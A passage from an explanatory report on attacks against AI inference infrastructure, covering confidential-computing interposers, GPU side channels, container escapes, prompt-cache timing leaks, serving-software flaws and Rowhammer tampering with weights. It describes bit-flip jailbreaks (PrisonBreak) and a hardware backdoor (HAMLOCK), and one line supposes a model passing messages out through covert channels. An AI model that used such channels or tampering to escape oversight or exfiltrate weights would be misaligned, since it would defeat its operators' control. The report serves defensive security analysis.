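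All of these software attacks target AMD processors, but that is weak evidence that Intel's are safer. Schlüter and colleagues also considered Intel but gave up because Intel's checks on internal routing are proprietary and undocumented. AMD publishes much more about how its processors start up, which made the research possible.

### The makers' exclusion of physical attacks

Intel and AMD don't regard the interposer attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. AMD had earlier responded to Battering RAM the same way in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Both companies also place DDRop outside their threat models.

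This position is reasonable for some uses. Confidential computing is still useful against a criminal who has taken over a hypervisor from another country, or an administrator who has no access to the server room, because neither can install an interposer. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that the makers designed server TEEs for data centres where the operator provides physical security, but they object that many services use TEEs so that customers don't have to trust the operator.

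The exclusion is hardest to accept when the cloud operator is the suspected attacker. The operator owns the building, employs the technicians and controls the host's software, so it has everything that TEE.fail and DDRop require. A developer can still rely on contracts, audits and the operator's fear of losing customers, but that means trusting the company, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. The problem is worse in networks that let anyone contribute a server, because attackers can work on machines in their own homes.

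An insider usually has a harder task because the attack requires both access to the rack and control of the host, which a well-run company gives to different people. DDRop weakens this separation because it needs only one brief visit to the rack. A bribed contractor could install the device during routine maintenance, and an accomplice or a hacker who has broken into the host could use it weeks later.

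A state has more ways to reach the hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that an attacker could plant an interposer or swap a memory module while the hardware is in transit, and that a government could compel access to a server. The low price of the parts matters less to a state than the device's small size and full-speed operation, which make it easier to hide. RAND's SL4 includes a requirement for hardware isolation of weights in use as a defence against state-backed groups. A confidential VM alone can't provide that defence if such a group could reach the server or its supply chain.

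Hardware makers can sometimes fix vulnerabilities that fall outside their threat models. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed a physical attack that might let someone run their own code on the security processor. AMD called the attack outside its threat model but had released firmware updates to address it. The interposer attacks, by contrast, exploit a weakness in the encryption circuits. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change these circuits with a microcode update, which is a patch to the processor's internal instructions.

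### What the available remedies can do

The most direct remedy for servers already in use is to keep attackers away from them, with locked and monitored racks, escorts for visiting technicians, and checks of memory modules on delivery and after maintenance. Guarding the premises would stop TEE.fail and DDRop if the guards and technicians are trustworthy, but it would do nothing against Fabricked or Mior.

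A lasting solution would restore freshness to memory encryption. The processor could keep a counter for each block of memory, increase it at every write, and use it in both the encryption and an integrity check. Writing the same data twice would then produce different ciphertext, so TEE.fail's dictionary would no longer work. Old data would fail the integrity check, which would expose the writes that DDRop drops.

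The guarantee is hard to provide for a large memory. A terabyte contains about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes, and an eight-byte counter for each would fill an eighth of the memory. Most of the counters would have to sit in memory the attacker can tamper with, so they would need counters of their own, and so on up to a layer small enough to fit inside the processor. Together, the layers would use about a seventh of the memory, and a single read could require several more. Real designs can compress the counters, but the extra work explains why the makers dropped the guarantee.

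*SecDDR* (2022) proposes a lower-overhead approach, in which the memory modules help authenticate the traffic and resist replayed data. Either approach needs new hardware, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for that as unrealistic. Meanwhile, an operator can turn on TDX's cryptographic integrity mode, which blocks DDRop's attack on other customers' VMs but not its forged reports.

Attacks outside memory can also make old data pass as current. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes research in which a malicious hypervisor made the security processor ignore recent data in the CPU's caches. The security processor then copied outdated pages from memory, and the VM lost its latest changes. Freshness counters in the memory controller also wouldn't stop Fabricked, because the diverted writes never reach the controller.

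Binding the CPU and GPU reports would prevent the simplest version of the attack on NVIDIA's attestation. The GPU could include the identity of the CPU it is connected to in its signed report, so a report from another computer wouldn't match. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could still attach a real GPU in confidential mode to an unprotected VM. Both reports would then match, but NVIDIA's driver would handle the weights and prompts in memory that the attacker can read. Binding therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't fix the weakness in the CPU's attestation.

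Proof of location deals with attackers who use their own machines. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun to check that a TEE is in a known cloud and others are introducing lists of approved processors. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show that a confidential VM is running in a data centre.

The protection from a list of approved processors depends on the physical security of every machine on it. An attacker who extracts the attestation key from one approved server can sign reports elsewhere that appear to come from that server. An attacker can also use DDRop to forge a report on an approved server itself. A list is still worth having because it would rule out the easiest attack, in which someone buys a server and takes it apart at leisure, but it can't protect against the data centre's own staff.

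Revoking a key helps once someone discovers a theft. The processor maker can withdraw the certificate for a stolen attestation key, and verifiers that check for withdrawn certificates will reject reports that depend on that key. But TEE.fail's reports came from a machine with full trust status, so nothing in them would have prompted a revocation. DDRop doesn't expose an attestation key, so there may be nothing to revoke except the approval of the whole machine. Revocation also can't protect weights that a thief has already decrypted.

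Firmware flaws such as Fabricked are easier to deal with, as long as the developer sets the key management service to refuse processors running firmware older than AMD's minimum version.

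## Leaks between customers who share GPUs and serving software

The attacks on Intel's and AMD's processors require control of the host or physical access to the server, but one customer can spy on another without either. Someone who rents part of a GPU, or just opens an account with the same inference service, already has work running on hardware that handles other people's prompts. What they can learn about another customer depends on what the two share.

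### Ways to divide a GPU

By default, a scheduler gives each program on an NVIDIA GPU a slice of time in turn. Cloud companies use NVIDIA's vGPU software to extend this to virtual machines (VMs). Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026) explain in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* that a manager in the hypervisor gives each VM its own part of the GPU's memory. It then lets one VM at a time use all the computing units, for a few milliseconds at a stretch. Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr all rent out GPUs this way.

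NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) instead runs several programs at the same time. It divides the computing units among the programs, but they share caches and memory control, according to *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025). They also share one CUDA context, roughly the GPU's equivalent of a process. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (2026) proposes driver changes to stop one program's fatal memory error from crashing the others. Without such changes, MPS is a poor choice for customers who don't trust each other.

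The strongest way to divide a GPU is Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced with the A100 in 2020. It splits a GPU into up to seven instances, each with its own computing units, L2 cache slices, memory controllers and memory channels. A cloud company can assign an instance to a VM. NVIDIA's *MIG-Backed vGPU* describes this arrangement as hardware-level isolation.

A container packages a program with the files it needs and limits which parts of the machine the program can access. Containers don't divide the GPU, so operators often combine them with one of the other methods.

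| Method | What each tenant has alone | What tenants share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time slices (vGPU) | A part of GPU memory, and the computing units during its turn | Caches and address-translation tables, one after another |
| MPS | A share of the computing units | Caches, memory control, one CUDA context |
| MIG | Computing units, L2 cache slices, memory channels | Some address-translation hardware, and often the driver |
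| Containers | A separate view of files and processes | The host's operating system kernel and GPU driver |

A leading model fills many whole GPUs, so another customer is unlikely to be using part of the same chip. Smaller models, possibly including those that filter requests, are more likely to run on a divided GPU.

### Data left behind in GPU memory

The simplest leak occurs when one program finishes and the next can read the data it left behind. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) reports this leak in the local memory of GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Local memory is a small, fast store inside each of a GPU's computing units. The attack program can be under ten lines long. It declares a block of local memory, writes nothing to it, and copies out whatever is already there.

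Researchers used data left in a GPU's local memory to read another user's chat with a seven-billion-parameter model on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. The attacker first uses the leftover data to identify which open model the victim is running, then downloads a copy. The model's last layer multiplies its input by a large table of weights to choose the next word. The weights are too large for local memory, but the input fits, so the attacker can recover the input from the leftover data and take the weights from the downloaded copy. Repeating the multiplication gives the victim's answer. Each run of the attack program recovered about 5.5 megabytes, which added up to 181 megabytes per question, enough to reconstruct the answer with high precision.

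By February 2024, Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips and Qualcomm had patched some devices, while AMD was still investigating. Google had confirmed that some GPUs from Imagination also leaked, and Imagination had released a fix. NVIDIA said its GPUs weren't affected, perhaps because researchers had found similar leaks on them years earlier. Clearing memory between users prevents this kind of leak, and NVIDIA's confidential mode clears memory at every reset.

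### Side channels across partitions

Clearing memory doesn't stop attacks that measure delays. Jin and colleagues attacked vGPU through the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores recently used translations from a program's memory addresses to physical ones. The attacker fills the TLB with their own entries before their turn on the GPU ends, and the victim's program then pushes some of them out. On their next turn, the attacker checks which entries take longer to use, which reveals the parts of the TLB the victim used. The researchers used this method to identify the websites open on another customer's virtual desktop with up to 91% accuracy, and to detect hidden opponents in a computer game. NVIDIA decided that this was not a bug, but said newer GPUs would isolate the TLB better.

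MIG should prevent such attacks, but Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) found that its instances still shared the last level of the TLB. On a commercial cloud, they used this shared TLB to send data between instances at up to 31 kilobits per second. This was a covert channel, which requires a program on the victim's side to send the data deliberately. At that speed, sending a trillion-parameter model of two terabytes would take about 16 years, but sending a 256-bit decryption key would take less than a hundredth of a second.

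A side channel doesn't need the victim's cooperation. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues found one in the L2 cache, which MIG does divide. A memory barrier is an instruction that makes earlier memory operations finish before later ones start. On an H100, a barrier in one instance slowed a particular load instruction in the others by under 1%. Starting a kernel also triggers a barrier, so an attacker who keeps timing that load instruction can see when the neighbour's kernels start.

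They recorded these patterns for 20 language models and trained a classifier on them that identified the model with about 94% accuracy. For one small model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, they could also count the exact number of tokens in 97.4% of answers that were 30 to 100 tokens long. The H200 behaved the same way. On older A100s, starting a kernel triggered no barrier, so the attack on language models didn't work. NVIDIA's documents say that combining MIG with confidential computing prevents cache attacks, but this remained untested because NVIDIA hadn't yet released the driver that combines them.

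*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, October 2026) reported two more leaks on NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a CPU and a GPU in one module. The GPU counts how often it reads each region of the CPU's memory, and after 256 reads it signals the driver to move the data closer. All MIG instances share one pool of these counters, and containers on the machine share the driver. Either shared resource can reveal a neighbour's activity.

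Nazaraliyev and colleagues measured how long the driver took to move data. From these timings, they told 20 language models apart with up to 94% accuracy and estimated the number of tokens one model had processed to within about five on average. A classifier trained on one provider's machine still identified 72% of cases on another's. They could also recognise programs that ran only on the neighbour's CPU. NVIDIA replied that the leak was too coarse to count as a security issue and that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. The researchers object that their attack doesn't require shared NVLink.

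NVIDIA has a point that the leaked information is coarse, since none of the attacks on MIG recovered a word of a prompt or any weights from an unsuspecting victim. The length measurements also relied on the assumption that the victim processes a fixed number of requests at a time, such as one. Lengths would be harder to measure on a busy service that mixes many customers' requests. Still, the covert channels could matter if malicious code, or a model trying to pass messages out, were already running inside a partition. Giving sensitive work a whole GPU removes most of these channels.

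A neighbouring tenant who could read GPU memory directly would be a much greater danger to the weights. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how this might happen through a badly separated management network, or from another tenant's GPU on the same high-speed network. Serving software stores weights in large, orderly blocks, so an attacker can reconstruct the model from the raw bytes alone. CloakLM shuffles the model's layers and scatters them across memory. This makes theft more laborious, but an attacker who controls the host's operating system can read the map of where the layers are stored and undo the shuffling.

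### Escaping a container

A tenant can gain that control by breaking out of a container. In July 2025, the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Many cloud AI services use this toolkit to connect containers to a machine's GPUs. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes an attack that needs a container file of only three lines.

When a container starts, the toolkit runs a set-up program on the host with full administrator rights. That program accepted settings from the container, including LD_PRELOAD, the Linux setting that Trail of Bits had also found exposed in Meta's system. The attacker's file points LD_PRELOAD at a library inside the container. The set-up program loads the library and runs the attacker's code with those rights. On a server shared by several customers, the attacker could then read or change everyone's data and models. MIG would be little help,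 because the host's administrator controls the driver that sets up the partitions.

The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity and affected every toolkit version up to 1.17.7. Wiz reported it at a hacking contest in May, and NVIDIA announced the fix on 15 July, two days before Wiz published its findings. EGI SVG's advisory *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025) gave European research-computing sites a week to patch. On 18 July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation, according to the flaw's official entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025).

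Wiz had already reported a similar container escape in the toolkit in 2024, and later a way around the fix, according to The Hacker News. It had also used container escapes to reach customers' data at two AI hosting services, Replicate and DigitalOcean. Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong barrier and that each customer should also have a separate virtual machine (VM). If that VM is confidential, an attacker who takes over the host still can't read its memory directly. But a confidential VM doesn't protect customers from each other if their containers share the same VM.

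### Why a cached prompt answers faster

Most customers of an inference service send text to a shared model and never run code on the service's machines. The serving software may reuse computation done for one customer when it handles another's request.

In a language model, the intermediate values for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with the same words produce the same values until they diverge. The serving software can keep these values in the KV cache and process only the new part of a later prompt. This is called prefix caching, and it saves a lot of computation when thousands of requests begin with the same instructions.

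To find a match, the software divides the prompt into blocks and computes a hash of each. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) gives the usual rule:

h₀ = H(block 0), and hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, block j)

Each hash includes the one before it, so a block matches only if everything before it matches too. The hashes don't include the customer's identity, so anyone who sends the same opening words gets the cached values and a faster reply.

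Suppose that the lawyer's contract is 4,000 tokens long and follows a public template, and that the attacker knows everything except the client's name, which comes after token 320. The model processes 10,000 new tokens per second, other delays add 50 milliseconds, and each block has 16 tokens. The attacker tries one name after another and measures the time until the first token of the reply:

| Attacker's prompt | Tokens in the cache | Time to first token |
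| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong name | 320 | 418 ms |
| Right name, followed by the rest of the template | Nearly 4,000 | About 50 ms |
| Right name, followed by the wrong text | 336 | 416.4 ms |

With the template, the attacker can identify the right name from a single attempt, but without it, the response times for right and wrong guesses differ by only 1.6 milliseconds. If ordinary network delays vary by about 10 milliseconds, the attacker would need roughly 700 timings of each to see that difference clearly. Even that may not work, because the attacker's first attempt puts the guess into the cache, so every later attempt is fast whether or not the lawyer ever sent it.

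### Testing real services

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then a second account sent a prompt that shared the first 95% of it. The researchers compared 250 replies to such prompts with 250 replies to entirely new ones. They counted a provider as caching only if the probability of a difference that large between the two sets arising by chance was less than one in 100 million. Each test cost at most about $8.

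The researchers detected caching at eight providers. At seven, including OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, customers in different organisations shared a cache for at least one model. Anthropic shared its cache only within an organisation, as its documentation stated. Response times also revealed that one of OpenAI's text-analysis models processes text strictly from left to right, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them.

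They failed to extract an unknown prompt word by word because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token. They are also sceptical of an earlier extraction attack, which took over 200 measurements per token on a local machine with no network delay and required the attacker to clear the cache. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) also finds that success depends on the prefix length, model size, load and hardware. The risk is greatest for text an attacker can mostly guess, such as a form with one private field.

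Isolation by account can also fail when customers reach a provider through another company. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) examined OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many providers under its own accounts. Fahey found no cache sharing between accounts when customers contacted OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly in late 2025. When requests went through OpenRouter, all three providers treated its customers as one organisation and shared the cache among them.

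Fahey tested one model per provider. Fireworks answered cached prompts in 386 milliseconds on average, compared with 428 for new ones. Timing alone was inconclusive with Groq, but the attacker could instead read the number of cached tokens in each reply. Cross-customer tests hit the cache every time with Groq and 4.8% of the time with OpenAI. Customers who gave OpenRouter their own provider accounts to use were isolated again.

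### Separate caches or deliberate delay

A separate cache for each user prevents these leaks. How much it slows responses depends on how much text users have in common. The Stanford researchers who ran the 2024 audit expected little slowdown, because different users rarely send the same long text. That seems right for private documents but not for an application that puts the same long instructions before every request. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that separate caches lengthened the typical wait for the first token by about 45% with a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load, and made it several times longer with smaller models as load increased. They were promoting an alternative, so their tests may favour workloads with a lot of shared text.

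The provider could also keep a shared cache and delay cached replies so that they take as long as uncached ones. This would still save computing time, but users would lose a reduction in waiting time of up to 73%.

Mirage delays replies only when someone seems to be guessing. It counts how many different continuations customers have tried after a sensitive opening. Once the count passes a limit, it delays replies to match the time an uncached prompt would take. It delays every token by the same amount, because delaying only the first would release the next few in a burst and reveal that the prompt was cached. In tests on three published attacks, Mirage reduced their success to nearly the rate of random guessing, with up to 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches.

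Yan and Zhang acknowledge that the first few guesses are not delayed. An attacker who has narrowed a client's name to five candidates may need no more guesses than that. A separate cache is safer for legal or medical text, and a provider can keep much of the benefit of sharing by sharing only the instructions it has marked as public.

### What encryption leaves visible

Caching attacks come from other customers, but someone who can only watch network traffic can also learn about a chat. Assistants send their answers a few tokens at a time. Encryption hides the words but usually not their length, so the size of each packet reveals how long the text inside is. In 2024, researchers used these sizes to reconstruct parts of encrypted answers. Others extracted information from the delays between packets.

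Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) showed that an eavesdropper can identify the topic of an encrypted conversation with a language model without recovering any words. The researchers asked 28 commercial models many versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, along with thousands of unrelated questions. Classifiers trained on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets separated the two groups almost perfectly for most models.

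They also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the chosen topic. For many models, an eavesdropper could set the classifier so strictly that every conversation it flagged was about the topic, though it would miss most of the conversations that were. That would be enough for a government or internet provider looking for people to investigate. An eavesdropper has to train the classifier on each topic in advance.

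OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of a streamed answer, and Mistral made a similar change. Providers can also send several tokens together or insert dummy packets. Microsoft found in tests that each of these measures weakened the attack but didn't eliminate it. Sending the whole answer at once would hide the timing of the pieces, but users would have to wait for it, and its total length would still be visible.

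Even when a model runs in a confidential VM, a hostile cloud operator can see a more revealing pattern inside the server, namely which memory addresses the tokenizer reads. The tokenizer, the program that splits a prompt into tokens, looks up pieces of text in large tables. Encrypting the VM's memory doesn't hide the addresses of these lookups from the host. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *OTRO* that an attack called TDXRay mapped addresses to table entries and reconstructed prompts on Intel TDX with over 90% similarity to the original.

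The standard defence, oblivious RAM, moves and disguises memory accesses so their pattern carries no information. A common version made the tokenizer about 19 times slower and roughly tripled the wait for the first token. Lee and colleagues reduced the added wait to almost nothing for prompts of realistic length by keeping several shuffled copies of the tables and reshuffling one while the others are in use. Their method still reveals the prompt's length. If a confidential service has no such defence, a user who sends it a contract must trust the operator not to carry out this attack.

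### When the serving software itself is the way in

These leaks give an attacker only fragments, but a flaw that lets the attacker run their own code in the serving software can expose every customer's prompts and the model weights. This is because one program handles all the prompts and directs the GPUs that hold the weights. Researchers found several such flaws in widely used open-source serving software in 2025 and 2026.

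Many security flaws in serving software came from pickle, a Python format for saving and sending data. A pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as a program opens it. In November 2025, the security company Oligo reported that several projects, including vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, accepted pickled data over internal network connections without checking who had sent it. The flaw had spread because developers copied code from one project to another. A firewall helps keep attackers from reaching those connections, but it may not stop an attacker who has already compromised another machine in the cluster.

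Other flaws could be exploited by anyone who could send a request. In August 2025, Wiz disclosed three flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server that an attacker could chain together. An oversized request produced an error message that included the name of a private memory area. Triton let users register memory areas by name without checking whether they were private, so an attacker could register this one and write to it to take control of the server. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in release 25.07.

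vLLM had a flaw that year in a feature that accepts prompts as ready-made numbers instead of text. A malformed set of numbers could write outside its assigned memory, which could crash the server or possibly run the attacker's code. Another, disclosed in 2026, affected servers that accept video. A faulty image produced an error message that gave away a memory address, and a specially made video then exploited a bug in the decoder. vLLM's developers fixed the two flaws in versions 0.11.1 and 0.14.1. SGLang had a different problem in 2026, in which a malicious model file could run code through the template that formats prompts. That threatens operators who download models from strangers more than those who serve their own.

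Confidential computing doesn't stop any of this, because the flaw lets the attacker's code run inside the protected area, where it can read prompts and send commands to the GPU. Attestation doesn't help either, because the flawed software is the approved version.

A developer can limit the damage by giving the serving software less access. In Anthropic's 2025 design, for example, most of the serving software has no access to the weights. Video and image decoders can run in a separate sandbox without access to other customers' data. Fixing flaws quickly also matters, and on a confidential service the developer must also withdraw the old version's access to keys.

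## Tampering with weights and checking what was run

An attacker who gets into the serving software can alter a model as well as read its data. In August 2026, Oasis Security disclosed a flaw in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's tool for running AI agents. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026), an attacker could take full control of the local model server used by an agent if a developer visited one malicious website.

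Such changes matter for safety because a test result applies only to the combination of weights, software, settings and hardware that the developer tested. The served weights might differ from the tested ones by a few bits. The serving software might round the weights more coarsely to save memory, choose tokens by a different rule, or leave out an instruction or a filter. OpenAI's test for attacks on infrastructure showed that settings alone can matter a great deal.

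### What one flipped bit does

Many models store each weight in 16 bits. In the FP16 format, one bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent and ten hold a fraction:

value = ± 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction / 1024)

A weight of 0.01 has an exponent of 8 and a fraction of 287. Changing one of its bits can do almost nothing or a great deal:

| Bit changed | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
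| None | 8 (01000) | 287 | 0.0100 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 8 (01000) | 286 | 0.0100 |
| Top exponent bit | 24 (11000) | 287 | 655.5 |

Flipping the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. The bit is 0 in every FP16 number with magnitude below 2, which includes nearly all of a typical model's weights. The model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to many others, so one weight of 655 can outweigh the rest of the sum. BF16, another common 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits, and the same flip would turn 0.01 into about 3.4 × 10^36.

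### Rowhammer on GPUs

An attacker can flip bits in memory without permission to write to it. Memory chips hold each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. If a program opens the same row thousands of times in quick succession, charge leaks in the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. Researchers have used this effect, called Rowhammer, against CPU memory for over a decade. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to use it against the memory of a discrete GPU, NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out.

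The memory restores every row's charge many times a second, so the attacker has to work fast. On the A6000, flipping a bit took at least 12,300 openings of one row within a refresh period of about 22 milliseconds. A single GPU thread is too slow for that, so Lin and colleagues used many threads in parallel. The memory also has a built-in defence that detects rows opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours. It can track only 16 rows in each bank, a section of the memory chip, so the researchers got past it by hammering 17 or more rows at once.

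This produced eight flips across four banks. To aim a flip at a model, the attacker reserves much of the GPU's memory, finds a weak cell, and frees the piece containing it just before the victim's program requests memory. In the test, two users took turns on the same GPU, and the memory manager reused freed space immediately. Across five image-recognition models, flipping the top exponent bit of a weight cut average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. Flips in the fraction bits had almost no effect. The attacker can't choose which weight the flip hits, but eight attempts were enough on average to ruin a model.

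An attack that removes a model's refusals but leaves its abilities intact would be harder for an operator to notice than one that makes the model get everything wrong. *PrisonBreak* (2025), by Coalson and colleagues, reports using at most 25 chosen bit flips to jailbreak language models, so that they answer requests they were trained to refuse. Such a model could still pass a quick check of its general quality.

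In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer on the same card to take over the whole GPU. They targeted the page tables, which record which memory each program may use. The attacker flips a bit in an entry of their own page table so that the entry points to another page table. The attacker can then edit their own permissions and read or change anything in the GPU's memory. The researchers copied a language model's weights this way. They also gained full administrator rights on the host by corrupting data that NVIDIA's driver accepted from the GPU without checking. This worked even when the host's IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, was on.

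### How far error correction helps

Both attacks required error-correcting code (ECC) to be off. With ECC on, the A6000 is thought to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, enough to correct one flipped bit or detect two. Three flips can look like one flip in a different bit, in which case the hardware "corrects" the wrong bit and passes on bad data without a warning. ECC reduced the A6000's speed by 3 to 10% on machine-learning tasks and takes up about 6% of its memory. Some cloud companies leave it off.

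After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised users to turn ECC on, but that is no longer a complete defence. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) hammers the rows next to the target much harder than the decoy rows that distract the built-in defence. Without ECC, this caused 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, up to 23,500 times as many as GPUHammer. Most were single flips that ECC would correct, but the 16 banks tested also had 387 double flips and two triple flips.

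With ECC on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one stopped the GPU until someone reset it. Lin and colleagues also gained administrator rights on the host. The search for suitable memory cells took four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. They had the machine to themselves, so they haven't shown that a customer on a shared cloud GPU could do the same.

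The flips occurred on the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, which all use GDDR6 memory. GPUThor caused none on the A10, L4, L40 or A30, and GPUHammer caused none on the A100. The A100 and the larger chips that followed it use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a different structure and may have a stronger built-in defence. Newer HBM also corrects errors inside the memory chip, which can hide single flips. But HBM may still be vulnerable, because the researchers tried only patterns they had developed for other memory, and the count on the A6000 rose from two flips per bank to over 14,000 in little more than a year.

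Separation between customers gives leading models better protection. An attacker has to control memory rows close to the victim's, and NVIDIA's MIG and confidential modes prevent this because customers in those modes don't share memory banks. As with other attacks between customers, a small model on a shared card, such as a safety filter, is at more risk than a leading model that fills its GPUs.

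NVIDIA issued new guidance on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, told its members that NVIDIA advises combining ECC with IOMMU protection, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and using data-centre products where the stakes are higher. NVIDIA thinks the IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. It does not block every attack, since the GPUThor attack that used a triple flip worked with the IOMMU on.

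Monitoring has gaps too. Lin and colleagues found that the A6000's count of corrected errors became unreliable after a few thousand and then almost stopped rising. Attackers may also be able to disable the monitor. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* describes a since-fixed flaw that let anyone with network access to NVIDIA's monitoring tool crash it. Over 2,000 GPU servers had the tool open to the internet.

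### Tampering that leaves the weights unchanged

Operators can detect altered weights by comparing them with a known good copy. GPUBreach describes an attack that avoids this check by changing the program that multiplies the weights. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library contained over 5,000 branch instructions, which decide what part of the program runs next. Disabling one of them reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models from 57–80% to about 0.1%. The models still gave answers in the right format, at nearly the same speed. Finding the right instruction took under two hours.

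A malicious chip could do something similar. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, an attack that splits a backdoor between the model and the hardware. The attacker adjusts up to three of the model's neurons to output unusually high values when an image contains a chosen trigger, such as a small square. A hidden circuit in the chip detects those values and forces the answer the attacker wants. On an ordinary chip, the model misclassified fewer than 1% of images with the trigger, and two standard backdoor scanners found nothing. On the malicious chip, the simplest version of the attack succeeded every time.

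If a developer tested this model on clean hardware and then served the same weights on the malicious chip, the test result would be correct for the clean hardware but would not show how the model behaves on the chip. HAMLOCK tested the attack on image classifiers, for the kind of custom chips found in phones and cars, and nobody has reported such a circuit in a data-centre GPU.

### Altered answers through a server's control processors

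In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated an attack that changed a language model's answers while the model was running, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. In one test, the altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, it told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute and left no sign on the user's side.

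An attacker can get into a server through one of two small computers that help run it. A baseboard management controller (BMC) lets staff restart and repair the server remotely. A data processing unit (DPU) handles network traffic and security tasks for the main processor. It can also read and write the host's memory by direct memory access, so an attacker who controls the DPU can change the model's weights or code there. Lyakhov's *bootkit in front of a bootkit* describes how to bypass the start-up checks on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU and attack the host from it.

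The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach the DPU or BMC, and certain security settings have to be off. NVIDIA replied that it "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of" and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN thought they were credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks. That partly supports NVIDIA's response, but operators who have left the protections off are still at risk.

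Getting into a BMC may not be hard. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that in August the security researcher HD Moore disclosed 123 vulnerabilities in BMCs and related systems. The new flaws raised the share of BMCs on companies' internal networks that an attacker could easily get into from 12% to about a third.

NVIDIA's confidential mode should block the direct route, since it protects the memory of both the VM and the GPU. A developer without that mode depends on the IOMMU settings and on keeping the management network separate.

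### Faults that nobody intended

A processor can also give a wrong answer because of a manufacturing defect or wear, without crashing or reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. In 2021, Meta described a faulty processor core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156. The core got many similar calculations right, which makes such faults hard to find. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it traced six of 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days to silent data corruption. That count includes only errors that caused a visible problem.

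Software bugs can affect far more users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) explains why some of Claude's answers got worse that August and September. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, but after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic, that rose to 16% in the worst hour. Another bug occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that didn't belong, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

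The last bug was in the compiler that prepares programs for Google's TPU chips. Serving software often picks each new token from a short list of the most probable ones. For speed, Anthropic used an approximate method to make the list, but the bug made it return wrong results for some batch sizes. Anthropic switched to the exact method, which is slightly slower.

Nobody had attacked Anthropic, and the weights and software were the approved versions, so attestation would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users' complaints were an important sign, but they were hard to interpret because the three bugs overlapped and affected different hardware at different rates.

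### Checking the weights

In the simplest check, the developer signs a hash of the tested weights. The server hashes the file it loads and runs the model only if the two hashes match. A core that hashes two gigabytes per second would take about 17 minutes to hash two terabytes of weights, and 64 such cores would take about 16 seconds. The chance of an accidental match is negligible.

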